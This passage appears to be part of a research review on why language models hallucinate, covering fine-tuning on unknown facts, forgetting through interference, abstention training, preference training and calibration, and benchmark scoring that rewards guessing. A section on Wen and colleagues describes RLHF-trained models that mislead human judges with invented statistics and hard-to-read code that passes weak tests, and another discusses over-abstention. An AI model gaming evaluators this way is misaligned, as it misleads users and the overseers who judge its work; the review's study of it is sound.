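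The controlled tests changed only the answers attached to unfamiliar examples and kept the other training details fixed, so they are good evidence that those answers shape what a model outputs when it lacks knowledge. But the tests used one 2023 model, and their questions closely resembled the training questions, so they don't show how far behavior learned from trivia would carry over to, say, legal advice.

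### Small models trained on a larger model's answers

Schulman also predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, because ChatGPT knows more than they do. In *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, Wee and Baghdadi (2024) tested a version of this prediction with Meta's LLaMA models. They gave the same trivia questions to a model with 7 billion parameters and one with 13 billion. They made a training set from each model's answers, keeping the right ones and replacing the wrong ones with "I don't know". They then trained the 7B model on either its own set or the larger model's.

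After five epochs, the 7B model got 426 of 17,524 test questions wrong when trained on its own set and 1,134 wrong when trained on the larger model's set. Averaged over the five epochs, training on the larger model's set led to 125% more wrong answers. Wee and Baghdadi conclude that this confirms the hypothesis.

The evidence is weaker than that. The larger model knew more, so its training set contained fewer "I don't know" answers, and the model trained on it abstained less. Across all five epochs, training on the larger model's set produced 3,937 more wrong answers, but also 3,935 more right ones. A model that had simply become more willing to answer could show the same pattern. A fairer comparison would keep the number of "I don't know" answers the same and change only which questions have them, as Kang and colleagues did.

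About half of the extra answers were right, which also suggests that the model trained on its own set had become too cautious. Wee and Baghdadi describe how SFT can cause this. If the person writing an example doesn't know who succeeded Joe Biden as president and writes "I don't know", a model that does know the answer learns to withhold it.

### Forgetting known facts, and a way to prevent it

Kaplan and colleagues repeated the Gekhman experiment in 2026 with newer models, mainly Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested it on held-out HighlyKnown facts. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered that question correctly before fine-tuning.

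In the first epoch or two, the model learned to answer in the expected format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell to 78% as the model learned the Unknown facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them all. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed high and ended at 96%. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B behaved similarly, ending at about 85%, 11 to 12 points lower than after training on known facts alone. Accuracy fell more on facts that the models knew less firmly. In the smallest model, accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell from about 64% to 43%.

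One remedy Kaplan and colleagues tested was to restrict which parameters could change. Updating only the attention parameters kept accuracy on held-out facts at 93%, because the model learned almost none of the new facts, though it still learned to answer in the right format. Updating only the feed-forward parameters caused as much forgetting as ordinary SFT. Updating only parts of the feed-forward layers gave results in between, with more forgetting when the model learned more new facts. In the 7B and 8B models, updating all the attention parameters could still teach the model enough to cause forgetting, and preventing it required updating just one attention matrix.

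Restricting the parameters is no use to a developer who wants the model to learn new facts. For this case, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, in which an earlier version of the model serves as a reference. They trained the model on known facts for one epoch, saved a snapshot, and then trained on the full mixture with the loss

cross-entropy on the training answers + λ × KL(snapshot ‖ current model)

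The second term works like the KL penalty in RLHF, with the snapshot as the reference model and λ (set to 1) in place of β. Accuracy on the held-out facts ended at 91%, about 2 points below its peak. The model learned 93% of the new facts, compared with 95% under ordinary SFT.

Several ways of limiting changes to the parameters themselves worked much less well. Penalising distance from the snapshot's parameters left accuracy on held-out facts at 81%. Protecting the parameters that seemed most important for known facts gave 83%, as did LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

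Self-distillation also worked when it covered only the snapshot's 76 most likely tokens at each position. Using 76 random tokens had no effect. The protection therefore seems to come from preserving the model's ranking of plausible answers, such as the countries a city might be in.

To test this on more realistic data, Kaplan and colleagues used 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers written by a larger model. They measured accuracy on 229 known facts and had another model judge whether each trained model's responses were better than the reference answers.

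| Training | Preferred to the reference | Known facts right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention parameters only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Ordinary SFT reached 86.9% on the known facts after three epochs and then lost 7.4 points, or only 17 questions, a much smaller loss than in the controlled experiment. The preference scores come from 200 instructions and varied by a point or two when the researchers retested the same model, so self-distillation's advantage over ordinary SFT in those scores could be due to chance. The results show the same direction of effect as the controlled ones, but they can't be used to estimate its size in a commercial model.

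### Why similar names interfere

Kaplan and colleagues then looked for the cause of the forgetting by teaching the 1.5B model the countries of invented places. Some places had realistic names built from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. In both cases, the model learned all the new facts and remained at least 90% accurate on the known facts in its training set.

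Accuracy on held-out facts about real places fell by 39 points after fine-tuning on a million invented places with realistic names, but by about 4 points when the names were random identifiers. Giving the invented places invented countries made little difference, so the damage depended on the place's name rather than on the answer.

The effect was gradual. Kaplan and colleagues also made intermediate names by replacing one or two tokens of a realistic name with pieces of identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal vectors for each kind of name were to its vectors for real cities, on a scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Then they taught the model 10,000 facts about each kind of name.

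| Names of the invented places | Similarity to real cities | Points lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Realistic, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Realistic, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 |

They explain this by treating the model's store of facts as an associative memory. Each subject x has a key vector k_x, and each possible answer y has an answer vector u_y. The memory W is the sum, over all stored facts, of each subject's answer vector times its key. To find how strongly subject x suggests answer y, the model computes

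score of y for x = u_yᵀ W k_x

and gives the answer with the highest score. For Milan, this should be Italy. Since the keys of different subjects overlap, a fact stored for one subject also affects the scores of others.

One small training step that teaches the model "Bergadena is in Greece" changes W, and so changes Milan's score for every country y by

η × ⟨u_y, u_Greece − ū⟩ × ρ

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which measures how much two vectors point the same way. The vector ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them for Bergadena. The last factor, ρ, is the overlap between the keys of Bergadena and Milan.

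Suppose the answer vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the model gives Greece a probability of 2% and Italy 10% when asked about Bergadena. The inner product is then 1 − 0.02 = 0.98 for Greece and −0.10 for Italy. If the overlap ρ is 0.7 and η is 0.1, the step raises Milan's score for Greece by 0.069 and lowers its score for Italy by 0.007, so Italy's lead shrinks by 0.076. If Italy started 0.5 ahead, the model would place Milan in Greece after seven such steps. With a random identifier whose overlap with Milan is 0.05, it would take 93 such steps.

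In practice the steps get smaller as the model learns the new fact, because its probability for Greece approaches 1 and the inner product approaches zero. This is why the forgetting stops once the model has learned the new facts. Other invented places belong to other countries and push Milan's scores in different directions. Kaplan and colleagues therefore treat the combined effect as mostly random, and estimate the chance that the model forgets a fact as

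g( m ÷ (η × √(S/d)) )

where m is the right answer's lead before training, d is the number of dimensions in the vectors, and S is the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with the old one. The function g falls as its input rises. A larger lead protects a fact, while more new facts or greater overlap put it at risk. With 100 times as many new facts and the same overlap, the typical push is ten times as strong.

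The derivation relies on assumptions that don't hold in the experiments, such as no two new facts sharing an answer. Kaplan and colleagues use it only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, and even these predictions are sometimes wrong if the similarities in the table are used as the overlaps. For a million random identifiers, S would be at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000. For 10,000 realistic names, it can't exceed 10,000. The formula therefore predicts more forgetting from the identifiers, but they caused a loss of about 4 points, compared with 10 for the realistic names. Part of the measured similarity is probably common to all names and harmless. The experiments are good evidence that resemblance between names matters, but the formula needs a better measure of overlap.

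### Copied behaviour, limited capacity or interference

Limited capacity is an unlikely cause of the forgetting in this experiment. If the model had been running out of room, a million random identifiers should have seriously damaged its existing knowledge, and they did not. The new facts also contained little information. Picking one of about 200 countries takes fewer than 8 bits, so a million such facts need about 8 million bits. Allen-Zhu and Li measured a capacity of 2 bits per parameter, which means a model with 1.5 billion parameters can hold 3 billion bits.

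Copied answering behaviour alone doesn't explain the forgetting either. Training with identifiers made the model answer without prior knowledge just as often as training with realistic names did, yet its loss of known facts was very different. The behavioural explanation could still hold if the model learned a separate habit for identifiers because they look nothing like ordinary names. The experiment doesn't fully exclude this, but interference explains more of the results, including why protecting the output probabilities works better than limiting changes to the parameters. Interference also fits the results of Zucchet and colleagues, who found that training small models on new biographies quickly damaged their recall of old ones.

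Interference might even explain the spread to other kinds of question that Gekhman and colleagues attributed to habit. A question about a founder can share names with a question about a location. The effect is smaller across question types, as one would expect if they have fewer names in common. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

Schulman's conjecture about invented answers could still be right, because Kaplan and colleagues count only errors on questions that the model could answer before. Their results therefore exclude invented answers, such as a made-up birthday for a stranger. The best evidence on those is the Kang experiment, in which the model guessed or declined depending on what the unfamiliar examples had taught it. Both accounts can be right. Learning new facts can make a model lose old ones through interference, and answering every training question can teach it to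 answer even when it doesn't know.

### Filtering and early stopping

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the model learns the Unknown facts. This worked well for Gekhman and colleagues, but they note that it may work less well when a training set mixes many tasks with different best stopping points.

A developer can instead remove the Unknown facts. In the Gekhman experiment, this barely reduced performance and prevented most of the later damage. Meta reportedly took care to match the instruction data for its Llama 3 models to what the models had learned in pre-training. But Unknown facts are hard to find. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model answers to sort one set of short questions, and a long answer may contain dozens of facts to check. Some newer methods, such as NOVA (described in *PRISM*), use less computation by estimating how familiar a text is to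 the model.

Filtering doesn't prevent all forgetting. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained two models only on MaybeKnown facts. Afterwards, 21% of Qwen2-7B's HighlyKnown facts and 14% of LLaMA3-8B's had dropped to a lower category. Some of these changes are noise, because a fact can change category when the same model is retested, but Li and colleagues attribute a significant part to the training. Mixing some HighlyKnown facts into a second round of training helped preserve them.

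Training only on the best-known facts can also make a model less accurate on lesser-known ones. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only on HighlyKnown facts, the 1.5B model's accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts fell from about 16% to 5%. The model may have become better at recalling easy facts and worse at recalling the rest.

A filtered training set also gives the model no examples of what to do when it lacks an answer. For cases where the new facts matter, *Stick to What You Know* cites another option from Liu and colleagues, who teach the model those facts through more pre-training before SFT. The SFT answers then stay within what the model has learned.

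### Training a model to abstain

Another approach keeps the unfamiliar questions but changes their answers. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes how R-Tuning does this. The developer finds the training questions that the model gets wrong, then trains it to respond to those with a refusal such as "I don't know" and to the others with the correct answer. In *R-Tuning* (2023), models with 3 to 13 billion parameters were more accurate on the questions they answered than models trained to answer everything. Their confidence was also better calibrated, and the larger models improved more.

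A model that declines some questions can become more accurate on those it answers while giving fewer right answers overall. When Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on half known and half Unknown facts, it answered every test question and got 43.0% right at the early stopping point. When they replaced the Unknown answers with "I don't know", it answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. As shares of all questions, this works out to a fall from 43% to about 36% for right answers and from 57% to about 22% for wrong ones, or about one right answer lost for every five wrong ones avoided.

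That exchange is probably a good one for medical questions, but someone looking for ideas to check might prefer the guesses. The change also made long training less harmful. After 50 epochs, accuracy on the questions the model answered was still 61.8%, although it answered slightly fewer questions.

Over-abstention partly results from how developers choose training labels. If a model would get a question right half the time and the developer checks it once, there is a 50% chance that the example will teach the model to decline. Labels can also go out of date during training. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, more than half of the MaybeKnown facts became HighlyKnown to Qwen2-7B after the first round of training, so refusal labels for those facts would have taught the model to withhold answers it could soon give reliably. Only 3% of the Unknown facts improved, so refusal labels are much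 safer for facts the model never gets right in many attempts.

Training a model to abstain addresses invented answers, while freezing parameters and self-distillation address forgotten facts. Developers can freeze parameters when they want to teach a format or style without adding knowledge, and use self-distillation when the model needs to learn new facts. So far, Kaplan and colleagues have tested self-distillation only on models with up to 8 billion parameters. The resulting model could still answer confidently about people who were not in its training data, because self-distillation keeps it close to an earlier snapshot that was trained only to answer.

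## How training on human preferences affects truthfulness and confidence

In preference training, a model learns from raters' choices between two answers instead of imitating one answer, so what it learns depends on what the raters notice. Raters can easily see that one answer is longer or more confident than another, but checking whether it is true takes much more work. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that professional fact-checkers take about nine minutes to check one model-written biography of a well-known person.

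### From a rater's choice to a false statement

Suppose a user asks about a little-known marine biologist, and raters compare two answers. One gives her field, followed by "I don't know when or where she was born." The other gives her field and an invented date of birth, home town and doctorate year. A rater who has only a minute can't discover that these details are false, and the second answer looks more helpful, so suppose 70% of raters choose it.

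A reward model fitted to these choices scores the detailed answer ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, points higher than the other. It cannot learn that the date is wrong, because no rater marked the error. From many such pairs, it can learn that dates, places and degrees go with higher scores.

The language model then trains towards those scores. With the usual KL penalty, the best it can do is to change the odds between two answers as follows:

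new odds = old odds × e^(reward lead ÷ β)

If the model wrote each kind of answer half the time before preference training, the detailed answer's share rises to about 84% when β is 0.5 and above 99.9% when β is 0.1. A moderate preference among raters can therefore make the model almost always give the detailed answer, and it can start to do the same for other people it knows nothing about. If the raters had checked a reliable source, most would probably have chosen the first answer, and training with the same formula would have made the model more likely to abstain.

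### Longer answers with more errors

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured how each training stage affected biographies written by Llama 2 70B. They fine-tuned the base model on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers, then applied DPO. They scored biographies of 183 people with FActScore, an automated method that splits a text into single claims and checks each against Wikipedia.

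| Llama 2 70B | Claims right | Right claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, shown five examples | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| Ordinary SFT | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Ordinary SFT and DPO | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| FLAME's SFT | 49.5% | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| FLAME's SFT and DPO | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 |

Ordinary SFT made the biographies more detailed and less accurate. Lin and colleagues attribute this to human-written answers that contained facts the model didn't know. Preference training then added 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 wrong ones per biography. Biographies became 22% longer, and answers to general instructions became 64% longer. The training still worked well by the usual measure of helpfulness, with an automated judge preferring the new answers to the old ones 73% of the time.

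In this experiment, the fine-tuned model judged its own answers to produce the preferences, so the results are evidence about rewarding general helpfulness with a single score, and only indirectly about human raters. The harm also varied with the questions. On 241 factual instructions from a general test set, preference training raised the share of correct claims from 38.6% to 41.6%.

FLAME changes both SFT and DPO. For SFT, the model first classifies instructions by whether they need factual answers. For those that do, Lin and colleagues replaced the human-written answers with ones the base model generated after seeing five similar examples. They kept the human answers for stories and other requests where facts matter less. For DPO, they ranked sampled answers separately by helpfulness and by the share of claims that retrieved documents supported, then trained on pairs from both rankings.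 They discarded factuality pairs whose answers differed greatly in helpfulness.

This produced 1.3 more right claims and 6.5 fewer wrong ones per biography than the ordinary recipe. The automated judge preferred FLAME's answers 51.2% of the time, so they were about as helpful. When asked about Marianne McAndrew, a rare name, the ordinary model wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while FLAME wrote a shorter one. Both rewards seem necessary to balance accuracy and helpfulness. When Lin and colleagues trained the ordinary SFT model on only the factual pairs, 47.1% of its claims were right, but the judge preferred its answers to the ordinary recipe's only 40.8% of the time.

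### Answers that persuade without being right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In a reading task, a version of Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The judges had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In a programming task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote a solution, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to test it.

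For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on human judgements of similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programming task, they had found that the students mostly relied on a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest ones.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers approved, before RLHF | Wrong answers approved, after RLHF |
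|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so approval rose because the wrong answers became more convincing. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer with invented statistics, and a judge gave the statistics as a reason for agreeing. The model had also invented evidence before RLHF, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model sometimes contradicted itself. Incorrect programs became harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

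Between 71% and 90% of judges, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes after the model was trained. They had not become less careful. Judges used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the training, and the students judging programs spent slightly longer on those from the trained model.

However, conditions in the reading task favoured persuasion. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too many to read properly in three minutes, and the model had to defend an answer even if it was unsure. The size of the effect may therefore be different for ordinary factual questions. The results also do not show that the models intended to deceive anyone, since training can produce this effect just by favouring arguments and programs that pass inspection.

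### Preference training that reduces errors

Kalai and colleagues count RLHF among the methods that have reduced hallucination. It could plausibly reduce common misconceptions, because raters are more likely to recognise a popular myth than a wrong birthday for a stranger. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) includes experiments on TruthfulQA, a test built around such misconceptions. Ordinary RLHF raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 41.1% to 46.5% and Mistral 7B's from 57.0% to 58.3%. When the models reasoned before answering, Mistral improved by about two points and Llama got slightly worse.

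Preference training can reduce errors much more when the preferences depend on accuracy. Tian and colleagues sampled ten short biographies for each of 296 well-known people. For each of 150 medical conditions, they asked six questions and sampled six answers to each. They compared every pair of responses to the same prompt, marked the one with the higher truthfulness score as preferred, and trained Llama models on these pairs with DPO.

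They computed the truthfulness score in two ways. One used FActScore. For the other, which needed no reference text, they turned each claim into a question, such as what instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and had a language model answer it 20 times. The score was the share of samples that gave the most common answer. This method rates a claim as more truthful when the model answers consistently, so it works only to the extent that consistent answers tend to be right.

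These results are for Llama 2 7B on people and conditions outside the training set. Llama 2 Chat is Meta's version, trained on ordinary human preferences.

| Training | Biographies, right and wrong claims | Biographies, share right | Medical answers, right and wrong claims | Medical answers, share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT for the task | 12.2 and 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 and 6.8 | 63.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 19.0 and 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 and 5.5 | 63.6% |
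| Pairs ranked with Wikipedia | 17.1 and 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 and 3.5 | 78.3% |
| Pairs ranked by consistency | 11.3 and 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 and 4.8 | 70.4% |

The model trained on the Wikipedia-ranked pairs made fewer wrong claims and more correct ones than the SFT model, so it didn't become more accurate just by writing less. It could still have learned to exploit flaws in FActScore, which served as both the reward and the test. To check this, Tian and colleagues had people fact-check answers from an earlier Llama model. The share of claims the fact-checkers judged correct rose from 58.2% to 84.6% for biographies and from 66.2% to 83.8% for medical answers.

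Llama 2 Chat did slightly better than SFT on these biographies, but the 70B version did much worse than SFT on Lin and colleagues' set, where only 33.2% of its claims were correct. The two experiments used different people, model sizes and SFT data. Adding detail harms accuracy less when a model writes about celebrities it has learned a lot about, which could explain part of the difference.

The improvement from factual preferences may be narrow. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on similar pairs for biographies. Nearly every preference method it tried improved biographies, but nearly all did poorly on open-ended questions, questions with false premises and short questions about particular entities. A model may learn which biographical details to leave out without becoming more careful in general.

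Developers must also decide how much information to give up for accuracy. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) lets the user make part of this decision by putting a target percentage in the prompt. The model learns to meet the target through SFT on answers about 500 entities, written for different targets. A user could then ask for a few reliable facts about a drug, or for a longer list of leads to check.

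### Confidence before and after preference training

In 2023, OpenAI published calibration plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before post-training, the probability GPT-4 gave to an answer closely matched how often answers with that probability were right. After post-training, the match was much worse. OpenAI also reported that post-training improved GPT-4's factuality, so a model's answers can become more truthful while its probabilities become less reliable.

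The formula for the odds suggests why. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and A is right on 60% of questions like this. SFT on correct answers would leave these probabilities unchanged, since they already match the true frequencies. But suppose the reward model scores A one point higher than B. With β at 0.5, preference training raises A's probability to 92%, although A is still right only 60% of the time. This happens even if the reward model always favours the answer more likely to be right.

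*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral 7B, and the results fit this explanation. The version trained with DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version with SFT alone were better calibrated. The comparison covers only one family of models. The paper also found that reasoning before answering can damage calibration, so preference training isn't the only cause.

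Researchers usually measure miscalibration with expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports an ECE of 19.5% for a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with DPO. Temperature scaling, which flattens all the model's probabilities by the same factor, reduced it to 11.3%. Further fine-tuning for calibration reduced it to 2.4%. However, training for low ECE alone gave a nearly perfect ECE but only 25% accuracy, because the model learned to guess at random and report about 25% confidence.

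A base model can also help correct a fine-tuned model's confidence. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used the Gemma 3 12B base model to adjust GPT-4o's confidence, cutting its ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%. For a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with SFT and DPO, a similar correction cut ECE from 25.2% to 5.4% on medical exam questions. These results show that some widely used models were still poorly calibrated in 2025, but they don't establish that preference training caused the problem in GPT-4o, because outsiders can't test its base model.

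### Why models state high confidence

Chatbot users normally see a model's words but not its probabilities, so the confidence it states matters more to them. Leng and colleagues tested whether reward models give higher scores to answers that state high confidence. They took pairs of identical answers and added a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one copy and from 0 to 3 to the other. A reward model and a DPO-trained model, which can also score answers, consistently scored the high-confidence copy above the other, even when raters had originally rejected the answer.

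Finished models showed the same preference. On a common-sense test, preference-trained models mostly gave confidence scores near the top of a 10-point scale, while their SFT versions used more of the scale. Explicit scores are rare in preference data, so this test may not measure how strongly reward models favour a confident tone in ordinary prose.

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary RLHF worsens calibration, but their figures are mixed. Llama 3 8B's expected calibration error (ECE) fell in 9 of 12 comparisons. On school mathematics problems solved step by step, its ECE fell from 43.7% to 25.7% while its accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which gives about 98.5% before RLHF and 99.6% after. Its calibration improved because it got more answers right, even though its confidence was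 already far too high and rose slightly.

They tried two remedies. The first retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers that raters chose and low confidence on those they rejected. The second removes the stated confidence before scoring the answer, then adjusts the score:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average reward) × (confidence − 0.5)

Here r is the answer's reward without the confidence statement, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. If the average reward is 1, an answer with a reward of 3 gets an adjusted reward of 4.6 when the model states 90% confidence and 1.4 when it states 10%. An answer with a reward of −1 gets −2.6 at 90% confidence and 0.6 at 10%. The model therefore gets the most reward by stating high confidence in answers that score above average and low confidence in the others.

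On the mathematics problems, the second remedy reduced ECE to 15.5%, with slightly higher accuracy than ordinary RLHF. By the same calculation, average stated confidence fell to about 92%. But the AUROC of stated confidence rose only from 0.52 to 0.56, still close to chance. The model was less overconfident overall, but its stated confidence was not much better at separating correct answers from wrong ones. One reason may be that the reward measures which answers people prefer, so it doesn't directly teach the model which ones are true.

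Newer commercial models can have the same problem. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) found that the stated confidence of GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had an ECE between 27% and 62% on two sets of labels, one for humour and one for emotion. Correction curves fitted to labelled examples reduced the ECE to about 3% or less. On the humour labels, however, GPT-5-mini's average squared error after correction was 0.235, barely better than the 0.25 it would have scored by always stating 50%. Such labels are partly a matter of opinion, so the models' confidence may be better calibrated on factual questions.

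Developers can therefore train or correct a model's average stated confidence fairly easily. Getting that confidence to distinguish right answers from wrong ones probably requires training on whether the model's answers were right, as Kadavath and colleagues did with P(IK). Even then, *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) warns that better calibration may lead users to trust answers that are still wrong.

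### The same method with different preferences

Lin and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with Llama 2 7B that helps separate the effect of DPO from that of the preferences. In one run, the model wrote both answers in each pair, and the one with the higher FActScore was preferred. After SFT on the model's own answers, 37.9% of the claims in its biographies were correct, and DPO raised this to 41.6%. In another run, the preferred answers came from the base model with access to retrieved documents, and the rejected ones from the same model without them. In the preferred answers, 55% of claims were correct, compared with 39% in the rejected ones. Yet after SFT on the document-assisted answers, training on these pairs reduced the share of correct claims in the model's biographies from 35.7% to 23.5%.

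Accurate preferences are not enough to prevent hallucination if the preferred answers contain facts the model doesn't know. The model can learn to write with the same level of detail, but at test time it has no documents to supply the details. The same problem could occur even if raters check every claim, when the answers they compare are written by people or by a more knowledgeable model.

Rewarding models for actual correctness can still prevent much of the harm. When Wen and colleagues did this, the models became more accurate and their remaining errors misled people far less often. Giving raters more time may not be enough by itself. One of the reward models for the reading task learned from judgements made without a time limit, and the judges' false approvals still rose by 24 points.

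The effect of preference training on truthfulness seems to depend mainly on the preferences and on where the answers come from. The loss of calibration depends more on the training method, because maximising a reward can push probabilities towards the extremes even when the raters are always right. Developers who improve their raters would still need to measure and correct the model's confidence separately.

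## Rewards and tests that favour guessing

Grading answers against a key removes the influence of raters who prefer a confident tone, but the usual scoring creates another incentive to hallucinate. A right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday therefore has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring the point if it guesses 10 September, and no chance if it admits it doesn't know.

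Kalai and colleagues prove that under this scoring, abstaining is never the best response to a question, however little the model knows. They assume that each question has a finite number of possible answers and that at least one of them would score 1. The answers' chances of being right must then add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a chance above zero. Giving that answer has a positive expected score, while abstaining scores 0. The argument still holds with web search, because a guess has the higher expected score when a search fails to settle the question.

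### Two models with nearly the same accuracy

In OpenAI's announcement of their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's reasoning models, gpt-5-thinking-mini and the older o4-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They repeated the comparison for the *Nature* paper, where they call the newer model GPT-5-mini. They gave each model the questions alone and then with an instruction to make its best guess.

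| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, OpenAI's figures | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini, OpenAI's figures | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-mini, second run | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, second run | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In OpenAI's figures, o4-mini scored slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy alone, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Even a penalty of 0.05 points per wrong answer would reverse the order, giving gpt-5-thinking-mini 20.7 points per 100 questions and o4-mini 20.25.

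Telling GPT-5-mini to guess raised its accuracy by 5.8 points and its error rate by 55.9 points. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, so the model had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong. When both models were guessing, it was slightly more accurate than o4-mini. Its lower accuracy without the instruction came from abstaining more often, which a ranking by accuracy would not show.

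### Penalties and thresholds

A test can discourage guessing by subtracting points for errors. Kalai and colleagues choose a confidence threshold t and set the penalty for a wrong answer at

L = t/(1 − t)

A right answer still scores 1 and an abstention 0. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying this by 1 − t gives p − t, so answering pays only if p is greater than t.

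Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly. With no penalty, its expected score is 0.6. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 and the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so it should still answer. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 and the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. (The preprint by Kalai and colleagues misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

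Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. If an abstention earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns nothing, the model should answer only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right.

Some human exams penalise wrong answers or used to, including Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Candidates usually know the scoring before they start. Kalai and colleagues propose telling language models the scoring too, by stating the rule in each question. They call the rubric open if the test states the rule and closed if it does not.

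With a closed rubric, a model can't adjust to the penalty. Answering whenever it is at least 50% confident would work well at a penalty of 1 but badly at a penalty of 9. With an open rubric, the best policy at every threshold is to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds the stated t. Researchers can test whether a model does this by comparing its accuracy and error rates at different thresholds, so the model doesn't have to state its confidence as a number.

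### Open rubrics on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues tested the idea in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucination. In this method, the model answers a question twice and then judges whether the answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and abstains otherwise.

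These results use a closed rubric. Each error rate is the model's accuracy minus its published score at a penalty of 1.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with consistency check | Wrong, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check cut errors by a third to two-thirds, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it.

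For the open rubric, Kalai and colleagues added an instruction that told the models how much credit an abstention would earn. With half credit, equivalent to a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the instruction improved the net score (the share right minus the share wrong) even without the consistency check. The score rose from 0.43 to 0.46 for Gemini, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5, from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok and from 0.07 to 0.14 for Claude. If the instruction didn't raise accuracy, errors must have fallen by at least 3 percentage points for Gemini, 13 for GPT-5, 20 for Grok and 7 for Claude.

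Adding the check raised the scores further, to 0.55, 0.30, 0.26 and 0.17. With an open rubric, the check helped at every penalty, including zero. At zero, the models were instructed never to abstain, so the second step instead picked the better of the two answers, which raised accuracy by one or two points.

The check also improved every model's score under a closed rubric with a penalty of 1, so penalising errors is enough for this method to raise scores. Stating the penalty also lets the same model abstain when errors are heavily penalised and guess when they are not penalised. Claude's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told to guess, so part of the gap between it and the other models came from abstaining more.

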